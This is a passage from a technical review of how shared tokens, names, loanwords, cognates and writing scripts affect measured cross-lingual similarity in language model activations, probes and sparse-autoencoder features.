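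The four settings allow a rough separation of form and meaning. With full overlap both groups of tokens keep the same form across the languages, and with no overlap neither does, so form can't produce the gap between the two groups. Form widens the gap in the high-similarity setting and works against it in the low-similarity setting. If the two effects add up, half the sum of the high- and low-similarity columns is the effect of meaning, and half their difference is the effect of form. The effect of form is then between 1.5 and 2.5 in all six pairs. The effect of meaning is 2.1 for Spanish and 2.6 for German, but 1.2 for Turkish and only about 0.5 for Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. On this reading, the reversal occurs in distant pairs because meaning has less influence there, not because form has more. That fits the explanation of Kallini and colleagues, who suggest that distant languages offer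 fewer clues from context to offset a misleading shared token. The calculation is crude because the numbers come from separately trained models and the two groups of tokens also differ in frequency.

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, found a similar effect using words that people had sorted by meaning. They listed 2,806 Dutch–English words with the same spelling and meaning, such as "winter", and 511 false friends, such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. They trained models in which the two languages shared embeddings for one group, both or neither. When a word had a shared embedding, its activations in the two languages were similar whether or not its meanings matched. The average activation of the text before the word hardly changed, so sharing a word did not bring the surrounding sentences closer together.

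These models also predicted shared words, again including false friends, more easily than comparable words found in only one language. Škrjanec and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to frequency, because a shared embedding gets training examples from both languages.

### Does the effect reach other tokens?

These similarity measurements mix the two roles, because the tokens that the researchers compared were often the ones that the languages shared. Tests of transfer can show whether sharing some tokens also helps with the rest. Kallini and colleagues trained each model further on an English task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it in the other language on a dataset called XNLI, where guessing gets about 33% right. The accuracies in the second language were as follows:

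| English with | Full overlap | High-similarity | Low-similarity | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

All the models scored between 74% and 80% in English, so those without overlap had learned the task. But they couldn't apply it in the other language. On a question-answering test scored from 0 to 100, the Spanish score fell from 52.8 with full overlap to 7.5 with none.

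The Spanish result alone doesn't show why overlap helps. With full overlap, 99.8% of the tokens in the Spanish test are shared with English, so what the model learned about them from the English task could apply directly. The Arabic result is more informative. In the high-similarity setting, only 10% of the tokens in the Arabic test are shared, yet accuracy is 61.1%. That is practically the same as with full overlap, where 61% of the tokens are shared. The few shared tokens seem unlikely to account for that accuracy by themselves. More likely, they helped the model align the other 90% during training.

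Meaning matters here too. The low-similarity setting shares 7% of the Arabic test, almost as much as the high-similarity setting, but its accuracy is almost 12 points lower. Many of the high-similarity tokens in the Chinese and Arabic text are English words that writers mixed into their own language.

Even so, low-similarity tokens raised accuracy in every pair. The Chinese model in that setting scored almost 20 points higher than the one with no overlap, although its most dissimilar tokens looked more alike than its most similar ones. One reason may be that low-similarity tokens are very common, making up 67% of the Spanish training text, against 19% for high-similarity tokens. The uses of a token in the bottom half of the ranking may also still have something in common.

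*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives evidence that the frequency of shared tokens matters. It trains models on two copies of English with separate tokens and measures how well knowledge generalizes from one copy to the other. Sharing the 2% most frequent tokens gave a score of 59.9%, and sharing 64% gave 89.0%. Of two equally large sets of shared tokens, the one that covered more of the text worked better. The percentage of vocabulary that two languages share is therefore a poor guide to how much the overlap matters.

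### Why did earlier studies find so little?

Around 2019, experiments on BERT-style models suggested that transfer between languages depends little on shared subwords. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with "Fake-English", made by replacing every English character with one that no other language uses. A model trained on English and Spanish scored 72.3% on the Spanish part of XNLI, and one trained on Fake-English and Spanish scored 70.9%. The loss was 0.7 points for Russian and 0.5 for Hindi. Shuffling the word order lowered the Hindi score much more, from 59.6% to 43.1%.

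Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, gave every word a language label, so the two languages shared no tokens. Average accuracy on XNLI in French, Russian and Chinese fell by about one point. When they gave each language its own embeddings and its own first six layers, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. They concluded that shared tokens play a minor part in cross-lingual transfer.

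With shared tokens, the BERT models and the newer models have similar Spanish results, at 72.3% and 74.6%. Without shared tokens, the BERT result falls only to 70.9%, while the newer result falls to 42.7%. It is unclear why the BERT models aligned their languages without shared tokens when the newer models mostly did not.

Segmentation does not explain the difference well. K and colleagues replaced the characters before tokenization, which can change where words are split. But Wu and colleagues also compared models that split words in the same places, and the French score still fell only from 74.0% to 72.1%. The training text does not explain the difference either. The newer models learned from translations, which should have made alignment easier, while the BERT models learned from separate Wikipedia articles.

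Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. BERT sees the text on both sides of a hidden word, whereas the newer models predict each token from the earlier ones, like most current chatbots. BERT also kept some links between the languages without a shared vocabulary. *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (Dufter and Schütze, 2020) tested three of these links in a small BERT trained on English and a relabelled copy. Both languages used the same special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word, and the same vectors for positions in the text. Training also replaced some words with random ones, which could come from the other language. With all three links, the model scored 0.70 out of 1 at matching words and sentences across the two languages. Without them, it scored 0.12, and a larger model scored 0.00.

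In experiments on next-token models, relabelled copies of a language don't align easily. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained models of 85 million parameters on two copies of English. When each copy made up half of the data, the embeddings of corresponding tokens had an average cosine of 0.02, and the model learned less well than two separate models would have. In contrast, K and colleagues' BERT had transferred from Fake-English to English almost perfectly. None of these studies changed only the type of model, so attributing the difference to it is still an inference.

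Segmentation can also inflate the token overlap between languages. A vocabulary that serves too many languages cuts words into short pieces, which coincide across languages more often. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares 39 models whose vocabularies all have 64,000 tokens but serve 2, 5, 20 or 419 languages.

### What small models can say about large ones

The experiments with relabelled tokens are good evidence that sharing a token can by itself make different meanings look alike. They are weaker evidence about how much current large models depend on shared tokens, because large models differ from the ones tested in several ways that favor alignment.

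The balance of languages in the training data may also affect alignment. Kallini and colleagues used about equal amounts of each language, while most large models learn mainly from English. Schäfer and colleagues found that two copies of English aligned much better when one made up 90% of the data. The average cosine between corresponding embeddings was then 0.28, and the cosine between activations in the second-last layer rose from 0.25 to 0.67. But they saw no such gain for English and French, so balance may matter less for real languages.

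The number of languages is another factor. A model trained only on English and Arabic can connect them only through the tokens they share, but a model trained on a hundred languages could also connect them through other languages, as in the Othello experiment with three languages. Larger models may help too. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that small models rely more on surface features and capture less meaning, which languages are more likely to share than surface features.

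Studies of existing models also find that languages can share directions and mechanisms when they have few tokens in common. Nguyen and colleagues' English negation direction worked in Chinese, which shares few tokens with English. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that grammatical mechanisms transferred between languages in different scripts more than its controls did, although token overlap seemed to help. Large models without overlap are therefore unlikely to score near chance, as the 85-million-parameter models did.

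Word form still influences activations in larger models, however. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares the activations of a single word used in different senses with those of synonyms, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the same word used in different senses had more similar activations than synonyms did. The comparison covers only words within one language. The effect may be smaller across languages, because a switch of language gives more signs that a word's meaning has changed than context within one language does.

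### False friends as a test

False friends share a form but not a meaning, so they can show which of the two a similarity measure responds to. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) gives the example of "polisi", which means "police" in Indonesian and "policy" in Malay. If such pairs score as high as true translations with different spellings, the measure is responding to form.

Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, collected English–German word pairs and computed the Jaccard similarity of their tokens. It averaged 0.32 for false friends, 0.30 for cognates and 0.015 for translations with unrelated spellings. Comparing false friends with cognates is therefore fair, because their token overlap is nearly the same and they differ only in whether the paired words share a meaning.

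For a concept direction, the test could work as follows. Suppose a researcher has computed a direction for physical pain from English texts and wants to know whether it applies to French. In French, "pain" means bread, and the word for pain is "douleur". The researcher writes French sentences that differ only in one noun, using "douleur", "pain" or an unrelated word such as "fromage" (cheese), and measures how far each activation lies along the English direction. The unrelated word gives the baseline:

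$$\text{effect of meaning} = s(\text{douleur}) - s(\text{fromage}), \qquad \text{effect of form} = s(\text{pain}) - s(\text{fromage})$$

Suppose the average scores are 0.5 for "douleur", 0.3 for "pain" and 0.1 for the baseline, "fromage". The true translation scores highest, but the effect of form (0.2 above the baseline) is half as large as the effect of meaning (0.4 above it). Without the baseline, the researcher might conclude that form had no influence. A real test needs many such words and has to use the same layer and token position as the original comparison, since form usually has more influence at the word itself than at the end of the sentence.

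The words also need to be chosen carefully, because false friends may differ in frequency or part of speech, as with the English verb "met" and the Dutch preposition "met" (with). Capital letters can also give two words different tokens, as with English "gift" and German "Gift" (poison). The test requires languages that share a script, unless the researcher trains a model with relabelled tokens.

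When a model fails a test of word meaning, the test may be at fault. Tanwar and colleagues asked five open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whether two words had the same meaning. Llama-3 was right about every identically spelled cognate and wrong about at least 97% of identically spelled false friends, so its answers followed spelling almost completely. But when the models had to choose between two definitions of a word, they did as well on false friends (69.6%) as on cognates (69.7%), even though the wrong definition for a false friend was its meaning in the other language. The models therefore had some knowledge of the difference that the first question did not bring out.

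## How much similarity comes from names, loanwords and cognates?

Names need the most care among the tokens that languages share, because they usually keep their spelling within one script and also reveal the topic. A text that mentions Barcelona, for example, is probably about Spain. If the texts with a concept come from different people or places than the texts without it, some names will appear more often in one class, and translation will copy this imbalance into every language. Loanwords such as "radio" and cognates such as "museum" and "museo" are less tied to a topic, but they can also make two languages look alike.

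### Spanish place names as a shortcut

The clearest example of names acting as a confound involves only one language. In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) trained BERT classifiers to distinguish German originals from German translations of Spanish texts, using 42,000 European Parliament paragraphs split equally between the two. They wanted the classifiers to detect the style and grammar typical of translated text. But the translations mention Spanish places more often and the originals mention German ones more often, so a classifier can use place names instead. Some of the same researchers had already found "Spanien" and "Barcelona" among the words with the most influence on such a classifier.

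A comparison between languages could go wrong in the same way. The German and French directions for "translated from Spanish" would both contain a component for "Barcelona", even if the model represented nothing about translated style.

Borah and colleagues measured how well topic alone could separate the two classes. They used topic models, programs that group texts by content without seeing the labels. In each topic, some share of the paragraphs belongs to the larger class, and the average of these shares, weighted by the size of the topic, is what they call the topic floor:

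$$\text{topic floor} = \sum_i \frac{|t_i|}{N} \cdot \frac{\max(|t_i \cap O|,\; |t_i \cap T|)}{|t_i|} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(|t_i \cap O|,\; |t_i \cap T|)$$

Here $t_i$ is the set of paragraphs in topic $i$, $O$ and $T$ are the sets of originals and translations, and $N$ is the total number of paragraphs. For example, if 75 of 100 paragraphs about fishing are translations and 60 of 100 about banking are originals, the floor is (75 + 60)/200, or 0.675.

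In the real data the result ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the number of topics. Borah and colleagues recommend 0.62 as the baseline for this dataset instead of 0.5. A little of the increase is due to chance, because small groups rarely split exactly in half. With 42,000 paragraphs in 207 topics of equal size, a random grouping would give about 0.53. The researchers describe 0.62 as an upper bound on how much topic contributes, since some of the topics may reflect real signs of translation. But that bound applies only to a classifier given only each paragraph's topic, and one that uses individual names could do better.

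To measure the effect of names, Borah and colleagues replaced each one with a label for its type, so "John will go to Berlin" became roughly "PERSON will go to PLACE". Accuracy was 0.92 with the original text, 0.90 when they masked names only in the test data, and 0.89 when they masked them in the training data too. These small drops may understate the effect because the masking was poor. In a hand-labelled sample, the program that marked the names found only 42% of them, and 35% of what it marked was wrong. After masking, "alpen" (Alps) was still among the most influential words for originals.

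Accuracy also understates how much names can matter to a concept direction. If style is enough to classify most paragraphs, removing the names will change few decisions, even if the classifier had been using them. The names would still contribute to a direction computed as a difference in means.

In a stricter test, Borah and colleagues replaced every word with its grammatical category, such as adverb or article, and trained a smaller BERT on the result. It reached 0.78, well above the topic floor, so the translations differ from the originals in grammar. This masking also removes vocabulary typical of translations, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.78 doesn't measure the effect of topic alone.

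### True and false statements about cities

The data used to find a truth direction can consist of little besides names. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". Each city appears in one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries at random, in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" would not usually be true.

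This design removes most of the imbalance in individual names. A little remains because a city's own country can't be its false one. If a fifth of the cities were in China and the rest were in many countries with few cities each, "China" would end 20% of the true statements but only about 16% of the false ones. Li and colleagues translated this dataset into 15 languages, so every language has the same leftover imbalance.

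Even when the names are balanced across true and false statements, "Lyon" occurs with "France" only in the true one. A model could respond to the association between the two names rather than to the truth of the sentence, and it would do the same in French, where both names are spelled the same way. Marks and Tegmark test this possibility with negation, because "The city of Lyon is not in France" contains the same association but is false. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements was reversed when the statements contained "not", which fits association better than truth. The two directions became orthogonal in later layers and then aligned. A similar direction for city statements in English and French may therefore represent association in one layer and truth in another, and only data with negated statements would show the difference.

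Names may also explain why some of Li and colleagues' probes did worse than chance. In the smallest Qwen model, the Burmese probe classified only 33% of about 300 test statements correctly, which is too far below 50% to be bad luck. If the true statement about a city is in the training data and the false one is in the test data, a probe that has learned to connect the city's name with "true" will get the test statement wrong. Li and colleagues report an 80:20 split but don't mention a rule that keeps a city's two statements together. If this explanation is right, the probe vectors in the weaker languages partly represent which cities happened to appear in true statements in the training data.

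The scores are also consistent with a benefit from familiar spellings. In four of the five models, probes did better in Hawaiian than in Hindi (65% against 50% in the largest Qwen model), although Hindi has far more speakers. Hawaiian uses Latin letters, so many city names probably kept their English form in translation. Li and colleagues did not control for names or script, and the two languages differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that spelling caused the gap.

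A model can represent truth in some form without shared spelling. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) trained separate probes in eight languages on the same 1,500 claims. The Arabic probe for Llama-3B had an AUROC of 0.871, within 0.06 of the English one. Since each probe was trained on its own language, this is evidence that the model encodes truth, or something correlated with it, in both languages, but not that it uses the same direction for both.

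### A study of 101 concepts in 135 languages

The effect of spelling is hard to isolate in sentences because they share too many other features. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, used single words instead. They express 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a set of basic concepts such as "water", "night" and "tree" whose words languages seldom borrow from one another. Mathewson measured the activations for these words in 135 languages, using the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The activations come from the model's encoder, which processes the text before another part writes the translation.

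Mathewson split each activation into four parts:

$$e_{c,\ell} = \bar{e} + \mu_c + s_\ell + \varepsilon_{c,\ell}$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average of all the activations, $\mu_c$ is what concept $c$ adds in every language, $s_\ell$ is what language $\ell$ adds to every concept, and $\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$ is the remainder. The remainder contains everything specific to one word in one language, including its form and any peculiarity of its meaning. Mathewson computed the split for words on their own and for the same words in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river."

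| Share of the variance | Word alone | Word in the English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |

The language-specific part of the representations is large enough to hide most of the shared meaning. Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. A ratio near 1 means translations are no closer together than unrelated words. For words on their own, the ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 obtained with shuffled concept labels. Subtracting each language's mean raised it to 2.46.

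Shared tokens do not explain this agreement. When Mathewson measured the distance between translations only for script-disjoint pairs, which have almost no tokens in common, the corrected ratio was 2.60, slightly higher than for all pairs. The increase may come from the mix of languages, since 92 of the 135 use Latin script and many of those have little training data. Languages with less data were farther from the others on average (0.30 against 0.24).

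However, similarity did follow family relationships. Within groups such as the Slavic or Romance languages, languages whose words sounded more different were also farther apart in the encoder (rank correlation 0.65). The correlation was still 0.57 for 53 related pairs written in different scripts, such as Russian and Polish. Cognates may therefore be associated with greater similarity even when they share no tokens, perhaps because related languages also divide up meanings in similar ways.

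The English sentence made the languages look more alike. Mathewson scored each concept by its average cosine over all pairs of languages, after removing the overall mean and the three directions with the most variation. The average score was 0.45 for words alone and 0.58 for words in the sentence, even though Mathewson measured only the word's own activations. The encoder's attention, which passes information between tokens, mixes the same English context into every language's word. Concepts ranked in much the same order in both conditions, with "louse" lowest and "night" highest when the words were in the sentence.

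When both classes of a contrastive dataset use the same template, its effect cancels only as far as it is the same for both.

### What loanwords add

Mathewson also tested 60 words for modern things in 39 languages, many of them loanwords, such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet". Their spelling similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer word. Edit distance is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into the other. "Museum" and "museo" need two changes, so they score 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The loanwords averaged 0.26 across languages, about double the basic words' 0.13.

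| Words | Spelling similarity | Raw cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Loanword list | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| All 101 basic concepts | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Concrete nouns among the basic concepts | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Other nouns that are not loanwords, such as "hammer" | 0.13 | 0.78 |

Mathewson attributes the loanwords' high similarity to their spelling. Their similarity is 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of the two groups of nouns, which are a fairer comparison than a list that includes pronouns and verbs. Spelling may account for only part of that difference, because "Internet" means nearly the same thing everywhere, while many older words have several meanings that differ from language to language.

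Among the basic concepts, by contrast, spelling seems to matter little. In the 92 Latin-script languages, it explained about 1% of the variance in the concepts' similarity scores ($R^2$ = 0.012), while the type of concept, such as people, animals or pronouns, explained 25%. But this is weak evidence, because basic words are almost equally dissimilar in spelling whatever the concept, so spelling could not explain much of the variance even if it had a strong effect. The reported slope and a spread of 0.17 in the similarity scores imply that the standard deviation of spelling similarity is only about 0.014.

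The slope was steep enough that an increase in spelling similarity from 0.13 to 0.26 would raise a concept's predicted score by 0.17, although the margin of error runs from a drop of 0.14 to a rise of 0.48. The regression is therefore consistent with a substantial loanword effect, but it does show that spelling differences are not why "night" is more similar across languages than "louse".

The number of tokens per word was a more important surface feature for concrete nouns. After the correction for dominant directions, basic nouns had an average cosine of 0.75 and the other nouns 0.65. But the other nouns were longer, with 2.21 tokens per word against 1.73, and the difference in cosine was no longer significant once Mathewson accounted for this. Splitting a word into more tokens may therefore lower the cosine even when the concept is shared.

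### Differences between concepts

The difference between two words' activations is closer to a concept direction than a single word's activation is. Mathewson subtracted the activation of one word from that of another in each language, for example "fire" from "water", and measured the cosine between each language's difference and the average difference over all languages. The cosine averaged 0.82 for 15 related pairs and 0.86 for seven unrelated ones, such as "tree" and "red" or "stone" and "sleep". The unrelated pairs scored higher because their words are farther apart. Across all 22 pairs, a pair's average cosine correlated at 0.84 with the distance between its two concepts.

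The reason is the same as for the ceiling on cosines between noisy directions. If $D$ is the distance between the average positions of two concepts and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the language-specific deviations, then

$$\text{consistency} \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

The consistency is 0.71 when $D = \sigma$ and 0.95 when $D = 3\sigma$, whatever the two words mean. Two individual languages are less similar to each other than to the average. If their deviations are independent, the cosine between the two languages is the square of the consistency, so a consistency of 0.84 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.71.

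The difference between "tree" and "red" is stable across languages because each word has a similar position in every language, even though no speaker needs a concept that runs from one to the other. A high cosine between languages therefore does not mean that the model treats a contrast as a concept. Researchers who compare concept directions need a baseline of unrelated contrasts whose classes are equally far apart.

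Some of the advantage of related pairs remained after Mathewson made this correction. Related pairs were slightly above the trend with distance (0.012) and unrelated pairs slightly below it (−0.025). Related pairs scored 0.82, compared with 0.78 for 15 new controls with similar distances and the same parts of speech. The difference was clearest in the language-specific remainders, whose average cosine was 0.17 for related pairs and zero for unrelated ones, with no overlap between the two groups. For example, if "man" was shifted from its usual position in a language, "woman" tended to be shifted in a similar direction.

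Word form could still contribute to that last result, because the controls match distance and part of speech but not how similar the two words look within a language. For example, "I" and "we" had one of the highest values, 0.34, and the Chinese word for "we" is the word for "I" with a plural ending.

### What a translation model can show about others

NLLB-200 learned only from translations. Training one encoder to support translation between any two of 200 languages strongly favors similar activations for sentences with the same meaning. General language models learn mostly from text in one language at a time, so their training puts less direct pressure on them to align languages. The 44.7% share for concepts is therefore not an estimate for Llama or Qwen. Other versions of NLLB-200 might also give different values, since Mathewson tested only one.

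The measurement problems are more likely than the percentages to apply to other models. The effect of distance on consistency follows from geometry, so it should appear in any model. In any model with attention, context from a shared English sentence can mix into a word's representation, although in a left-to-right model only the text before the word can do so. It is an open question whether loanwords raise similarity by a comparable amount in such a model. The result for script-disjoint pairs shows that a network can align basic meanings without shared tokens when its training rewards this, but general models might do so less completely.

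### Identical words in translation prompts

Shared words can also enter an experiment through its examples. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, studied how shared concepts develop across 26 stages of training in EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for European languages. They averaged the activations for a concept such as "mill" over several translation prompts, then inserted the average into a prompt to translate another word, such as "skirt", between two other languages. If the model then wrote the word for "mill" in the new output language, the inserted activations had carried the concept across languages.

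Each prompt begins with five solved examples. In one French–English prompt these are "août" (August), "animal", "critique" (criticism), "base" and "cage". Copying the French word gives the correct answer for three of the five, because they are spelled the same in English. Another prompt contains "pollution", "structure", "action" and "dépression", which differs from the English word only in its accent. A correct answer after such examples may come from copying the word rather than translating it.

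Körner and colleagues did not exclude identical words from the examples, but several of their controls address copying. One inserts activations from prompts in which the model only has to repeat an English word. The model could do this almost perfectly by the second stage of training, and early on it tended to copy even when it was supposed to translate. Another control requires that the two concepts in each test share no word in any of the languages. This prevents "mill" and "skirt" from being confused, but the word for a single concept can still look the same in several languages, as "culture" and "cultura" nearly do.

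Körner and colleagues also checked the model's output by hand. Without the inserted activations, the model copied French "coin" (corner) and "course" (here, racing) into English. It also copied "balustrade", which is arguably correct even though the dataset's answer was "rail". With the inserted activations, it translated "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it. They conclude that some of the apparent gains in translation came from such changes in behavior rather than from a better ability to translate.

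The Chinese results are the best evidence against shared spelling as the explanation. Activations from languages other than English and Chinese could make the model write the right Chinese word, which it could not have copied from "cultura" or "kultura". To check French–English results, researchers would count the words spelled identically in both languages, among both the examples and the answers, and report accuracy separately for answers that copying could not produce.

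### Masking and swapping names

Masking replaces each name with a label such as PLACE but doesn't change how often names appear. If place names are more common in one class than the other, the label will be too. The label is also the same token in every language, including languages that would otherwise write the names in different scripts, so masking can create a surface confound where there was none.

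Masking names also depends on a program that finds them about equally well in each language, and Borah and colleagues' experience suggests that this is hard even in German. Masking doesn't work for the city statements, because "The city of PLACE is in PLACE" is neither true nor false. Where masking is possible, lower similarity afterwards still has more than one explanation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that representations of truthfulness degrade under superficial changes to a statement's wording or format, so the unnatural masked text could weaken a direction that never depended on names.

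Replacing names with local ones keeps the text natural. For example, the Spanish data could keep the Spanish for "Ana is not in Madrid" while the English data uses "Emma is not in Leeds". The two languages then have fewer tokens in common, and a concept such as negation is unaffected. Both members of a contrastive pair must get the same new name, or the swap will add a difference between the classes. Local names also differ in familiarity, associations and number of tokens, all of which could lower the similarity of a shared concept. A true statement about Madrid may be false about Leeds, so someone has to check each swap.

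Comparisons of names across scripts need spellings that people really use. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, collected people's names in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When they converted the Devanagari names with five automatic methods, at most 4.5% of the results matched the usual Latin spelling.

Gopal and colleagues also show how to check a probe when names are the subject and can't be removed. The task was to decide whether two names, such as a pseudonym and a birth name, belong to the same person. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations, trained on Latin-script names and tested on Devanagari ones with a question in Marathi, had an accuracy of 0.925. But a simple classifier given only five measures of string similarity reached 0.933. They then chose new wrong answers whose names resembled each other about as much as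 the right ones did. The string classifier fell to 0.796, while the probe fell only to 0.908. The probe was therefore using more than those five measures, although it could still have used subtler features of spelling. This kind of matching needs a lot of data, because a close match was available for only 144 of the 601 pairs.

### Excluding cognates

A simple way to remove cognates and loanwords is to drop every translation pair whose edit distance is below a cutoff. In a contrastive dataset, this matters most for the words that differ between the classes. English and Spanish both have "terrible" and "horrible", and "excellent" is "excelente" in Spanish. If much of a sentiment dataset consists of reviews with these words, the English and Spanish directions will be computed from the same or similar tokens. The researcher can recompute them from reviews that use pairs such as "good" and "bueno".

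Some word pairs will be misclassified under any similarity cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 excludes "museum" and "museo" (0.67) but keeps "school" and French "école" (0.33), although both come from the same Latin word. Such misses matter little for surface confounds, since words that look different are unlikely to share many tokens. A greater problem is that two long words can share a token and still have a low score. Comparing the tokens directly, with the tokenizer of the model under study, would catch those cases.

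Edit distance can't detect cognates written in different scripts. Arabic and Hebrew, for example, have many cognates but no letters in common. *When Similar Means Different* (2026) tests language models on these pairs. Finding cognates across scripts requires romanization or a dictionary of word origins. These cognates don't add to token overlap, but they could still affect similarity if the model has learned how the two spellings correspond.

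Excluding cognates also changes which concepts remain. English and French share much of their scholarly and abstract vocabulary, so a list without cognates would contain more everyday words, with different frequencies and numbers of tokens. Among Mathewson's nouns, the number of tokens alone accounted for the gap between two lists with equally low spelling similarity. If similarity drops without cognates, the researcher has to compare the result with an equally large set of cognates that matches the remaining words in frequency, length and type of meaning. In closely related languages, such a set may be easy to find, but there may be too few words without a cognate to give a stable direction.

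## What changes when only the script changes?

Rewriting a text in another alphabet replaces nearly all of its tokens, including those in names and cognates, but keeps the words and their order. The comparison therefore rules out shared tokens as the reason a model's activations stay similar, and a difference in meaning as the reason they change. It works only if the conversion loses no information and the model was trained on plenty of text in both scripts. Few languages meet both conditions, and Serbian comes closest.

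### One language in two alphabets

Digraphia is the use of two scripts for one language. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) gives Serbian, Malay and Punjabi as current examples. Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other, so "Ana nije u Madridu." (Ana is not in Madrid) becomes "Ана није у Мадриду." The mapping is unambiguous from Cyrillic to Latin but has a few exceptions in the other direction, such as "injekcija" (injection), where Latin "nj" stands for two Cyrillic letters instead of the usual "њ".

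Converting Serbian text from Latin to Cyrillic letters changes almost all of its tokens, because even Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" are different characters to a computer. Only punctuation, digits and any words that the Cyrillic text keeps in Latin letters stay the same. The number of tokens also changes a little. In sentences that Karne tested, Gemma-3-27B's tokenizer used 1.98 tokens per word for Serbian in Latin letters and 2.26 in Cyrillic, compared with 1.24 for English.

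### Feature overlap between the scripts

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026) used Serbian to test whether SAE features depend on the script a text is written in. Karne machine-translated 30 triplets from English, each containing a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne then compared the features active at the last token in three or four layers of each of five Gemma 3 models.

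Averaged over the models, the Jaccard similarity was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts, 0.47 for a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. The paraphrase result helps to rule out memorization. Some Serbian websites publish every article in both scripts, so a model may have seen the same sentence in both, but it is much less likely to have seen a sentence in Latin letters and a matching paraphrase in Cyrillic.

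The averages hide large differences between the models, whose sizes range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters:

| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated sentence, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

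Karne concludes that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does. That is true of the three largest models, but in the smallest one, changing the script altered more features than paraphrasing did, and the overlap for the same sentence was not far above the baseline.

Sharing an alphabet with English made little difference by itself. In the largest model, unrelated Serbian and English sentences had an overlap of 0.164 when the Serbian was in Latin letters and 0.159 when it was in Cyrillic.

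Karne's second study, from June 2026, is larger and more careful. It uses 300 sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian, paraphrases that native speakers checked, and all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. Each comparison changes different properties of the text:

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
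| Wording | English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

In a middle layer, a text had about 22 active features on average, so an overlap of 0.73 means that the two Serbian versions share about 19 of them.

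The figure for language probably overstates what two unrelated languages would share, because Serbian and Russian are both Slavic. They have many cognates, some spelled identically, such as "вода" (water), so they share some tokens when both are written in Cyrillic.

The exact values also depend on the model and the SAE. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the scripts was only 0.48, though still higher than in the other comparisons. In Gemma-3-27B, a larger dictionary of features lowered all the overlaps. Differences in token count seem to matter little, since they explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two Serbian versions.

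### The shared full stop

Both studies compare the features active at the last token. Most of the sentences Karne prints end with a full stop, which is the same character in both scripts. Features that respond to a full stop, or to the end of a sentence, would be active in both versions whatever the sentence means.

Karne doesn't discuss this problem, but the random baselines largely account for it. The unrelated sentences are of the same kind and presumably also end with full stops, so their overlap includes the same features. A strict correction would assume that all of the baseline overlap comes from features active in every sentence, and remove those features. If each text has the same number of active features, the overlap that remains is

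$$J' = \frac{f - f_0}{2 - f - f_0}, \qquad f = \frac{2J}{1+J}, \qquad f_0 = \frac{2J_0}{1+J_0}$$

where $J$ is the measured overlap and $J_0$ is the baseline. For the largest model in the March study, this lowers the overlap between scripts from 0.65 to 0.51. For the smallest model, it lowers it from 0.50 to 0.11. A shared full stop therefore can't explain the result in the large model, but it could explain most of the overlap in the small one.

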